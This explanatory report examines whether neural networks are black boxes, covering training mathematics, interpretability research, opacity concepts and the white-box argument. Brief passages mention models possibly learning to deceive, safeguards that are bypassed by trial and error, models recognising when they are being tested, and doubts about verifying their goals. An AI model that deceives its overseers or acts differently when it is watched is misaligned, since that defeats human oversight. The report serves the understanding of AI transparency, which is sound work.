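# Are neural networks black boxes? Observing, tracking and understanding what is inside them

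## What a neural network is and the claim that it is not a black box

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. What it computes depends on adjustable numbers inside it. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by working through examples. Chatbots, image generators and translation programs run on neural networks, and the larger networks contain many billions of these numbers.

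People often call such a system a black box, meaning that nobody can tell how it gets from a question to an answer. Others reject the label, arguing that nothing is hidden because a network is ordinary mathematics and its owner can print out every number in it. In 2023 an investment firm made a version of this argument to the US and UK authorities.

### How a network computes

A neural network works only on numbers, so the input has to be converted to numbers first. An image, for instance, becomes a grid of brightness values. The numbers then pass through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule, called ReLU, leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Without such a rule, a stack of layers would do no more than a single weighted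 sum.

The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a neuron is one unit of a hidden layer. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, though many people call all of them "weights". The network uses the same parameters for every input to compute a new set of activations.

Take a network with two neurons that estimates how many ice creams a kiosk will sell. It receives the temperature, in tens of degrees Celsius, and the hours of rain. It has nine parameters, with values invented for the example:

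| Unit | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron A | 1.0 (temperature) | −0.5 (rain) | 0.5 |
| Neuron B | −1.0 (temperature) | 2.0 (rain) | −1.0 |
| Output | 1.5 (neuron A) | −0.5 (neuron B) | 0.5 |

On a day with 20 degrees and one hour of rain, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the calculation runs as follows:

- Neuron A: 1.0 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.0. The sum is positive, so the activation is 2.0.
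- Neuron B: −1.0 × 2 + 2.0 × 1 − 1.0 = −1.0. The sum is negative, so the activation is 0.
- Output: 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 3.5, which in hundreds means 350 ice creams.

Engineers call this a forward pass. On a colder day, with 10 degrees and two hours of rain, the same nine parameters give activations of 0.5 and 2.0 and an estimate of 0.25, or 25 ice creams. Anyone can see what each neuron does here. Neuron A's activation rises with temperature and falls with rain. Neuron B switches on when there is a lot of rain for the temperature, and lowers the estimate.

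### How training sets the parameters

Suppose the kiosk actually sold 300 ice creams on the warmer day. The estimate was off by 0.5, and squaring this error gives a loss of 0.25. The loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

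For the output's weight on neuron A, the slope is 2 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0. With a step size of 0.02, the weight drops from 1.5 to 1.46. The same calculation changes five of the nine parameters. The other four stay the same because neuron B's activation was zero that day, so the parameters connected with it didn't affect the estimate. A new forward pass gives an estimate of about 3.14, and the loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. Training a large network means repeating this step over an enormous number of examples.

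A language model is a network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers have two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, handles each token position separately and has much the same structure as the kiosk network, but with thousands of neurons instead of two. In a transformer, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP block.

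The model's final output is a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. To write text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding the answers they prefer.

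All of this is public, and engineers understand it well. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, places the limit of understanding here. People had to understand the network's structure, training method and training objective to write the code for them, but nobody wrote the parameters. If a user asks a chatbot for a poem about bees, each word of the poem depends on every word of the request, the words before it, a little randomness and millions or billions of parameters. Nobody can tell from the training code which poem will come out. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, makes the same point by noting that a gardener can sow a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

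### The claim in four premises

People who argue that a neural network is not a black box usually do so in a sentence or two. The longer version below is this report's own, and it separates steps that the short versions combine.

1. A network is a known mathematical function fitted to data, as a regression is.
2. Whoever holds the weights can record every parameter and every activation.
3. Parameter changes can be followed over time, by saving a copy of all parameters (a checkpoint) at intervals during training, and again before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data.
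4. Tools turn this record into understanding.

Conclusion: in a controlled deployment, the network can be treated as interpretable.

In a controlled deployment, the operator holds the weights, fixes the version, logs inputs and internals, and decides when parameters change. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can arrange this, but a customer using someone else's chatbot can't. "Interpretable" here means that the operator can explain why the network produced an output, well enough to anticipate what it will do with other inputs. If the word meant only "recorded", the conclusion would just repeat premise 2.

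The kiosk network meets all four premises, and a pencil is the tool that satisfies premise 4. With a large language model, most of the disagreement is about premise 4. If it fails, the operator has a complete record that nobody can read. Gyges accepts the description of a language model as "just statistics" but finds it misleading, because most people picture one or two numbers. Knowing that a language model is statistics tells you almost nothing about a particular model, just as knowing that rivers are water tells you almost nothing about a particular river.

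*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as its standard for how much understanding is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the race to build more capable AI, co-wrote the essay. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of any number in the program and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. This is a high standard, and an operator might manage with less, but engineers ordinarily expect to understand software they have built this well. Researchers are nowhere near that with language models. In 2026 they were still arguing about whether single neurons can be interpreted at all.

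### How the claim reached governments

In the autumn of 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for testing and approval guidelines. Venture capitalists and open-source advocates objected, the Press Herald reported, and some saw the big AI companies' support for regulation as a way to shut out competitors. In November the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its co-signatories sent Biden an open letter, mainly about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. In the post *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023), an engineer who signed the letter, described the worry that the order's broad definitions would stifle open development, which McNamara thinks makes flaws easier to find and fix.

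In the letter, Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that advocates of safety rules often raise the black box problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring the integrity of open-source models. The firm repeated the sentence in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords inquiry. There it also argued that academic researchers could not take a meaningful part in developing language models without open models, and that overbearing regulation would hand the lead to China. The black box claim supported this case because, if outsiders could already understand the models they downloaded, there would be one less argument for restricting downloads.

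Open weights let anyone who downloads a model record every number in it, as premise 2 describes. Recording the numbers doesn't establish premise 4, and the firm did not identify the advances that were supposed to close the gap between the two premises.

A US Senate policy roadmap, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, raised the possibility that companies with black-box systems were not complying with existing laws, some of which require a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had also made the firm's claim at a bipartisan Senate forum.

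Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, rejected the claim outright. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that tries to reverse-engineer networks from their internals, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false", and that no reasonable misreading could excuse it. Yudkowsky's essay quotes his reply. Casado conceded under pressure that the statement was untrue. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter, admitted that he had not proofread it and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the economist Tyler Cowen had also signed. The essay reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. It was written by campaigners and its tone is scornful,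 but the concessions came from the other side. *Lies and deception*, an article about the firm's later campaign against the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, cites the letter as an earlier case of the firm misleading lawmakers.

Research published after the letter doesn't support the claim either. In May 2024, *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024) reported what was then the field's most impressive result: researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found millions of features, groups of neurons that correspond to concepts, inside one of its commercial models. The researchers warned that many more remained to be found, and that finding them all with their current methods would take more computing power than training the model had. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "We don't understand how neural networks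 work". Nanda strongly agreed with him.

Some critics of the AI industry attack the black-box label from the opposite direction. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* treats the label as part of the industry's myth-making, which turns a gap in the mathematical account of how a model links words into a story about a machine with moral views. This is a fair criticism of what people read into the gap, but the mathematical account is still incomplete.

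### What developers themselves say

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". This tends to shock people outside the field, and Amodei thought their worry was justified. An ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei traced several practical problems to this lack of understanding. Developers can't rule out that a model has learned a tendency to deceive, and they find the tricks that get around its safeguards only by trial and error. The law also prevents some uses, such as mortgage decisions, which lenders must be able to explain.

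Amodei thought the problem could be solved, and the essay is largely a progress report. It describes how researchers traced a model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas: the feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which leads to Austin. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He expected interpretability to become a dependable way to diagnose problems, like an MRI scan for AI, within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company hoped to profit from these tools, which gave Amodei, its chief executive, a reason to present them as nearly ready, but even on his account premise 4 was still a goal.

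In late 2024, when many chatbots said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, the independent research lab Transluce demonstrated how the tools could be used to study the error. It had collected statistics on what makes each position inside a small open model activate, and had trained a second model to summarize them in English. When the researchers put the question to the small model, some of the strongest activations were at positions that the summaries linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. The number 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

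At least one leading group has since lowered its expectations. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that the Google DeepMind team was giving up the pursuit of complete understanding for narrower work that it can test on current models. One reason was an Anthropic study of whether a model recognises that it is being tested, in which the simple method of adjusting activations had worked better than more elaborate ones.

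Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team working out what its own models do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that month that checking whether models have the goals their developers intended "is starting to get really hard". He said that keeping up would take new techniques, for example ones based on interpretability.

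## What it means to call a network a statistical function

Nobody in this dispute denies premise 1, that a network is a known mathematical function fitted to data. A regression is also such a function, but people can usually read its coefficients, so they don't call it a black box. The coefficients are readable mostly for reasons other than the regression being a function, and most of those reasons don't apply to a large network.

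### The definition

Statisticians start from a family of functions, written f_w, where w stands for the full list of parameters. Each choice of w picks out one function. For the kiosk network w is a list of nine numbers, and the training step that moved one weight from 1.5 to 1.46 moved to a neighbouring function in the same family. Training searches for the w with the lowest average loss on n examples:

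average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ is the correct answer for it.

The output also represents a probability, p_w(y|x), of answer y given input x under the parameters w. The last layer of a language model produces one score per token. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The kiosk network fits the same scheme if we treat its estimate as the centre of a bell curve of possible sales, because minimising the kind of loss used for language models is then equivalent to minimising the squared error.

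Large networks can fit randomly labelled training data perfectly, yet still do well on new data when trained on real labels. Many researchers have treated this as a mystery peculiar to networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the effect with a 150th-order polynomial, trained with a penalty that is larger for high powers than for low ones. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but fits a simple curve when the data allow one. This is good evidence that networks obey ordinary statistics, but it concerns only how well a model will do on new data. Wilson also says that networks are in many ways not well understood.

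Others go further and conclude that there is nothing left to understand. Wegner (2025), in the newsletter post *The 'Black Box'*, argues that a function is fully determined by its definition, so nothing is hidden in a network whose weights are known. Hill, in the Communications of the ACM blog post *Bigger than a Blackbox*, calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box" and asks why anyone would expect a dog classifier to contain a unit for "wet nose". People may not even recognise dogs by the features they list when asked, and there is no reason to expect a non-human system to use human categories. Past societies, for example, explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and we would be astonished to find those categories in a network.

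Hill is right that a network needn't use our concepts, but also accepts that we can't force its workings into familiar ones, which is most of what other people mean by "black box". The argument also doesn't help anyone defending all four premises, because premise 4 can't be defended if Hill and Wegner are right. Hill thinks the search for meaningful units is misguided, and Wegner thinks there is nothing to learn from the weights because training could have ended on a different set.

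### Why people can read a regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and is in effect a network with no hidden layer. Suppose a bank uses this one, with invented numbers, to predict whether a borrower will default:

log(odds of default) = −3 + 0.7 × late payments + 0.3 × other loans

The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. A borrower with no late payments and no other loans has odds of about 0.05, or a 5% chance of default. One late payment multiplies the odds by e^0.7, which is 2.01, and the chance rises to 9%. A second late payment doubles the odds again, raising the chance to 17%. So the coefficient 0.7 is easy to interpret, because it means that each late payment roughly doubles the odds of default.

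Four things make this possible. The model has few terms, its inputs mean something to the bank, the effects simply add up (on the logarithmic scale), and the data single out one value for each coefficient. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew up a similar list in the form of three senses in which a model can be transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
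- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: we understand the training method well enough to prove, for example, that it will reach a unique solution.

Researchers still use these senses to classify models. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

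The kiosk network is simulatable, but a language model isn't. At one multiplication per second, day and night, a person would need about 32 years to compute a single token from a model with a billion parameters. People will disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but 32 years is too long by any plausible standard. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A regression with 100,000 terms isn't simulatable either, and Lipton concludes that linear models are not inherently interpretable.

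A neural network's inputs can be easier to interpret than a regression's. Networks usually work on raw material such as words or pixels, while a regression may need heavily engineered inputs to match their accuracy, and a coefficient on an obscure engineered quantity explains little. Networks are harder to interpret beyond the input layer. The last layer of the kiosk network is itself a regression, 1.5 × A − 0.5 × B + 0.5, but its inputs are the activations of neurons A and B. Training produces these inputs, whereas in most statistical models a person chooses the inputs to the final sum in advance.

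Wilson regards this as the main thing that sets networks apart. Two photographs of faces turned to the same angle can differ in nearly every pixel, yet a network trained to estimate the angle can learn similar internal values for both. This lets it estimate angles far from those in its training examples. It also means that the final regression uses inputs that nobody has named.

### A formula for every input

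In the bank's regression, a late payment has the same effect on the odds regardless of the borrower's other loans, but in the kiosk network, the effect of rain depends on the day. Six more minutes of rain lower the estimate by 7.5 ice creams on the warm day and by 17.5 on the cold day, because neuron B is also active on the cold day.

The kiosk network is still simple on any particular day. Once we know which neurons are on and which ones ReLU has set to zero, the rest is multiplication and addition. With t for temperature in tens of degrees and r for hours of rain, the whole network comes down to four formulas:

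| Neuron A | Neuron B | Estimate, in hundreds of ice creams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on | off | 1.25 + 1.5t − 0.75r |
| on | on | 1.75 + 2t − 1.75r |
| off | on | 1 + 0.5t − r |
| off | off | 0.5 |

The warm day falls under the first formula and the cold day under the second. Every ReLU network, however large, is likewise exactly linear in a region around almost any input, and an operator with the weights can compute the formula for that region. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, writes the formula as a product of the weight matrices, each followed by a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which neurons are off and on. Transformers are not exactly linear around an input, because attention multiplies activations together and uses softmax, but an operator can still compute a linear approximation there.

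So every answer has a true formula that looks like a regression, but it holds only until some neuron switches on or off. Saliency maps use such local slopes to highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and Lipton points out that moving a single pixel may make the map look quite different. An operator who wants to anticipate the network's behaviour on other inputs needs the other formulas too.

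The number of possible on/off patterns grows quickly with the number of neurons. Two neurons allow four patterns, and a hundred allow up to 2^100, or about 10^30. There can be fewer formulas than this, because not every pattern occurs and different patterns can share a formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with six neurons that has seven patterns but only three formulas. It is hard to find out whether large networks collapse in the same way. The paper proves that counting the linear regions exactly is intractable in general, even for a network with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two hidden layers, it is intractable in general to decide whether a network has more than one region.

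We can also write the network as one global sum, with a term for every path from an input through one neuron in each layer. Satkiewicz points out that each new layer multiplies the number of paths but only adds to the number of parameters. A network with 100 inputs and ten layers of 100 neurons has about 100,000 weights and 10^22 paths, so the sum, though correct, is far longer than the list of weights it was meant to explain.

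Satkiewicz suspects that a simpler linear model lies behind this detail, and tried to reveal it in three image networks by giving more weight to strongly active neurons when computing the slopes. The resulting images showed recognisable parts of the relevant objects. This is encouraging, but an image can look right to a person without helping to predict what the network will do.

### Different weights, same function

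If the bank's analysts fit their regression twice to the same data, they get 0.7 both times, provided no input duplicates another. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable when the data, or the model's behaviour, determine them uniquely. A network's weights are not identifiable in this sense, and a single neuron is enough to show it.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input weight of 2, an output weight of 3 and no bias. For an input of 1, its activation is 2 and it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the next layer. If the input weight is 6 and the output weight is 1, the activation is 6 and the contribution is still 1 × 6 = 6. Both versions contribute zero for negative inputs, and they agree on every other input too. Testing the output therefore cannot distinguish them, but an operator who logs activations for an input of 1 will record 2 in the first case and 6 in the second.

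*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its output weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. This works because doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that such rescaling fails for some other activation rules, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. Reordering the neurons of a layer leaves the function unchanged for all activation rules. For example, if neurons A and B of the kiosk network swap places and take their weights with them, the estimates don't change.

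Two neurons can be arranged in only two orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts 10^3498 orders for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. By comparison, the observable universe has at most about 10^82 atoms. Only the random numbers at the start of a training run determine which of these equivalent versions it ends on.

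A transformer's weights can be changed in still more ways without changing its output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that the query and key weight matrices in attention affect the result only through their product. One can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix, much as 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 give the same answer.

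Analysts therefore can't read a single weight the way the bank reads 0.7, but the problem is milder than it looks from the numbers. The product of 6 is the same in both versions of the neuron, and choosing between them is like choosing between metres and feet. Analysts can agree on a convention, for example by scaling every neuron's input weights to the same length and sorting the neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers separately and reordered the neurons of one to match the other. In some cases they could then average the two sets of weights with no rise in loss, because much of the apparent difference between the networks was in the order of their neurons.

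Even with a convention for scale and order, different weights can sometimes compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that nearly every ReLU design has some settings of the weights for which only rescaling and reordering leave the function unchanged. In such a design, the number of independent ways to vary the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, or 9 − 2 = 7 for the kiosk network. But they also constructed networks whose weights can change in other ways without changing the function, even though no neuron is superfluous.

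### Different functions, same score

Data can also fail to determine the function itself, in regression as much as in neural networks. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give four accounts of one killing. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) define the Rashomon set in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* as all the models in a class that perform about as well as the best one.

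They demonstrated the effect on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 facts about each applicant and a record of who defaulted. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time and a logistic regression 73.1%, a gap well within the margin of error. For some of the models they also scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the loss rose:

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Share of credit limit in use scrambled |
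| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The regression depends mainly on how much of their credit limit people use, and the additive model ignores it. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) notes more generally that models with indistinguishable test scores can process the data in substantially different ways.

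A readable coefficient therefore shows how one model uses an input, which may not match how that input affects the outcome in the world. In Lipton's example, a regression of flu risk on vaccination can give vaccination a positive or negative coefficient, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The bank can still see how its own model uses late payments. An operator needs the same kind of knowledge to explain a network's output, whether or not the network describes the world accurately.

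### Models that people can read by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues from the Rashomon effect that if many different models are equally good, some of them are probably simple, and people should use those. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accurate models must be complex. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest just as accurately. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and at a typing error rate of 1%, more than half of the forms would contain a mistake.

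Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this should happen often. When outcomes are partly random, as loan defaults are, complex models tend to fit random noise in the training data. Analysts notice this in testing and turn to simpler classes of models, where a larger share of the candidates are about equally good. If simple functions can closely approximate the complicated ones, some simple model will be among the best. On the FICO data, a computer took eight seconds to find a decision tree with seven end points that reached about 72%.

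Readable models can also be more accurate, because people can correct them. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalled that a black-box method for maintaining New York's power grid had suggested repairs that made no sense. When the team switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and with the data, some of which went back to the 1880s. The simple models then became more accurate than any of the black boxes had been.

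This argument is strong for tables of data with noisy outcomes, where it undercuts the usual excuse for using a network, but it doesn't carry over to chatbots. Rudin acknowledges that "unimaginably complex neural network models" dominate vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since the contents of a picture determine whether "chair" is the right label. That explanation fits language less well, because many different words can follow most sentences. Still, no model that fits on an index card can write a usable paragraph, so anyone who wants what a language model does has to use a large network. Lipton adds that demanding transparency could rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks, and that distrust of new methods isn't enough to justify giving up accuracy for transparency, for example in medicine.

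### What a test can establish without a look inside

The statistical view lets the operator of such a network estimate its error rate and calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suppose the operator fixes the model, runs it on 10,000 cases that played no part in training or in choosing the model, and counts 300 mistakes. The measured error rate is 3%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2 × e^(−2nε²) for n independent cases. Setting this bound to 5% with n = 10,000 gives ε = 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, or between 1.6% and 4.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

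The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is as good for a trillion-parameter network as for the kiosk. Wilson describes related bounds that use the training error and the size of the compressed model instead of a test set. One of them guarantees, with 95% confidence, that an image classifier with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on a standard set of small photographs.

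This test doesn't require looking inside the network, so a good result is a reason to rely on the network in some setting but not to call it interpretable. The error rate is also an average, so the 300 mistakes could all concern one kind of customer, and the test can miss rare failures entirely. If the operator had found no mistakes in 10,000 cases, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 bad answers a day for a chatbot that answers a million questions daily.

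The most important condition is that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test cases. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the hospital's records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively, and further cases from the same records would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true. People also change their behaviour to suit a model, as borrowers do when they ask for higher credit limits to improve their scores. Users can type anything into a chatbot, including requests designed to make it fail, and a test on last month's conversations doesn't guarantee how it will handle those requests.

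## Access to a network and understanding of it

Testing a network on new cases uses only its inputs and outputs, but an operator who has the weights can also inspect its internals. Whether the network is still a black box to that operator depends on what the term means. It can mean a system whose internals an observer can't inspect (the access sense) or one whose internals the observer can inspect but can't explain (the understanding sense).

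### Two meanings of "black box"

Access and understanding vary independently, so all four combinations occur:

| | People with access can explain it | Nobody can explain it yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The observer can inspect it | The kiosk network | A large language model on the operator's own machine |
| The observer can't inspect it | COMPAS, for a defendant | A commercial chatbot, for a customer |

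COMPAS, the tool for predicting re-arrest, is in the bottom row because its owner keeps it secret. Following Rudin, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that the tool's documentation suggests it isn't too complex to understand.

The statement "anyone can read the weights, so the network is not a black box" is true if "black box" refers to access, but it misleads listeners who take it to mean that somebody can explain what the weights do. People also make the opposite mistake of treating a lack of full understanding as a lack of access. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) describes a quiz that the physicist Barak Shoshany gave at a university event in November 2026. Shoshany asked which groups fully understand how systems like GPT or Claude work, and the answer slide read, "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!"

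Henry, a self-described armchair researcher, gave a talk at the same event arguing that AI is not a black box. He agreed that nobody fully understands these systems, but argued that anyone with the weights can read a model's internal state layer by layer, just as biologists can study the complete wiring diagram of a small worm while still disputing how the worm works. The two speakers therefore agreed on the facts, though either talk could have misled a listener. Shoshany's could have given the impression that nobody can look inside a model, and Henry's that looking inside is enough to understand it.

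The word "fully" also makes the quiz too easy. Nobody fully understands a brain either, as Henry points out.

### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers usually call this problem opacity, and they have drawn finer distinctions. Doboszewski and Elder summarise a 2016 scheme by Jenna Burrell that names three sources of opacity. The bank that predicts defaults can illustrate all of them:

- Secrecy: the bank keeps its regression confidential, so a rejected borrower can't find out that late payments counted against them.
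- Technical illiteracy: the bank publishes the formula, but the borrower doesn't know what a logarithm is.
- Scale and complexity: the bank switches to a large neural network, and its own analysts can't follow how the weights combine into a decision.

Publishing a model removes secrecy and teaching removes technical illiteracy, but neither helps with the model's scale and complexity. Scale and complexity are the source of opacity that matters for an operator who already has the weights and the technical knowledge to read them.

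*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes kinds of opacity by who is unable to explain a decision. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank refuses someone a credit card without giving a reason but could find one. It is "standard" when the bank's experts can't find the reason either. Müller adds that an applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification as well as a cause. A log of every activation is a complete causal history of the refusal, but it doesn't show whether the bank had a good reason. If analysts found that the network marks down foreign applicants, they would have explained the refusal and shown that it was unjustified.

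Much of this literature starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know, at that time, all of its elements that are relevant to knowledge. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes the stricter notion of essential opacity, which applies when the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. A language model seems to be essentially opaque to people, since a person would need decades to work through the calculation behind a single token.

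But the definition covers only the relevant elements. An accountant using a calculator doesn't need to know the state of every transistor. A large network is essentially opaque to us only if no description of what matters about it is short enough for a person to grasp. Premise 4 is in effect a prediction that tools can find such short descriptions.

A system can be opaque even when people wrote all of it. Astronomers use known physics to simulate the hot plasma around Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Doboszewski and Elder argue that these simulations are opaque because modellers don't always understand what makes them succeed or fail. Knowing the equations and having full access did not guarantee understanding there. Researchers with full access to a trained network have even less to go on, because its weights don't come from equations that somebody wrote down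 for a reason.

The philosopher Florian Boge divides the opacity of networks into two kinds. How-opacity concerns how training changes the network's function in response to data. A developer can watch the loss fall at every step without knowing why the steps led to this network rather than another. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned. Boge's example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. He quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to shape.

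Ratti describes a similar loss in psychiatry. Traditionally, a psychiatrist helps choose the quantities a model will use, such as the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan, and colleagues can check that choice against what the field knows. When a network constructs its own quantities from the pixels, colleagues have to work out what those quantities measure before they can judge whether the model should use them.

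Müller uses the term "deep opacity" only for what even a perfect expert can't know, and it concerns data more than networks. Suppose a hospital removes the names from its records and wants to promise anonymity. Someone might later combine the records with another dataset, or invent a better method of analysis, and identify a patient by a rare characteristic. People have been identified this way in databases that were thought safe to release. The hospital can know what current methods reveal, but not what future ones will. It can get a firmer guarantee by adding random noise to the answers it releases.

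An operator who logs a chatbot's activations is in the same position as the hospital. The logs derive from users' conversations, and nobody can promise that a future tool won't recover something personal from them. Interpretability researchers, however, have reason to hope that better tools will extract more from the same logs.

### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that neural networks are white boxes. Her wider aim was to oppose a moratorium on AI research. Later that year she and Quintin Pope developed the argument in an essay called *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The argument runs as follows:

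1. People can read and change every number inside a network.
2. They can cheaply compute the gradient, the full set of slopes that training uses, for any criterion they choose.
3. Nobody can do either of these things with a brain.
4. So people can analyse and adjust a network in ways that they can't analyse and adjust a brain.

Brains are harder to observe than artificial neural networks. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Scanners pick up only coarse signals such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the neurons. Parents cannot see what is happening in a child's neurons, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, which sometimes fail.

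An algorithm called backpropagation finds the gradient with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes. It works backwards through the network and finds the slopes for all the parameters together. Without it, a developer would have to nudge one weight, run the network again, note the change in the loss and repeat this for every other weight. For a model with a billion parameters, that would take a billion forward passes for one training step.

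Pope and Belrose add that experimenters can reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists can't do with people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that this won't hold for a future system that keeps learning as it works, because its weights will have changed by the next experiment. It does hold in a controlled deployment, where the operator fixes the version. In a comment on Byrnes's piece, Belrose denied that the wider argument depends on future AI resembling language models. She thought it would apply to almost any system that people align by computing changes to its internals.

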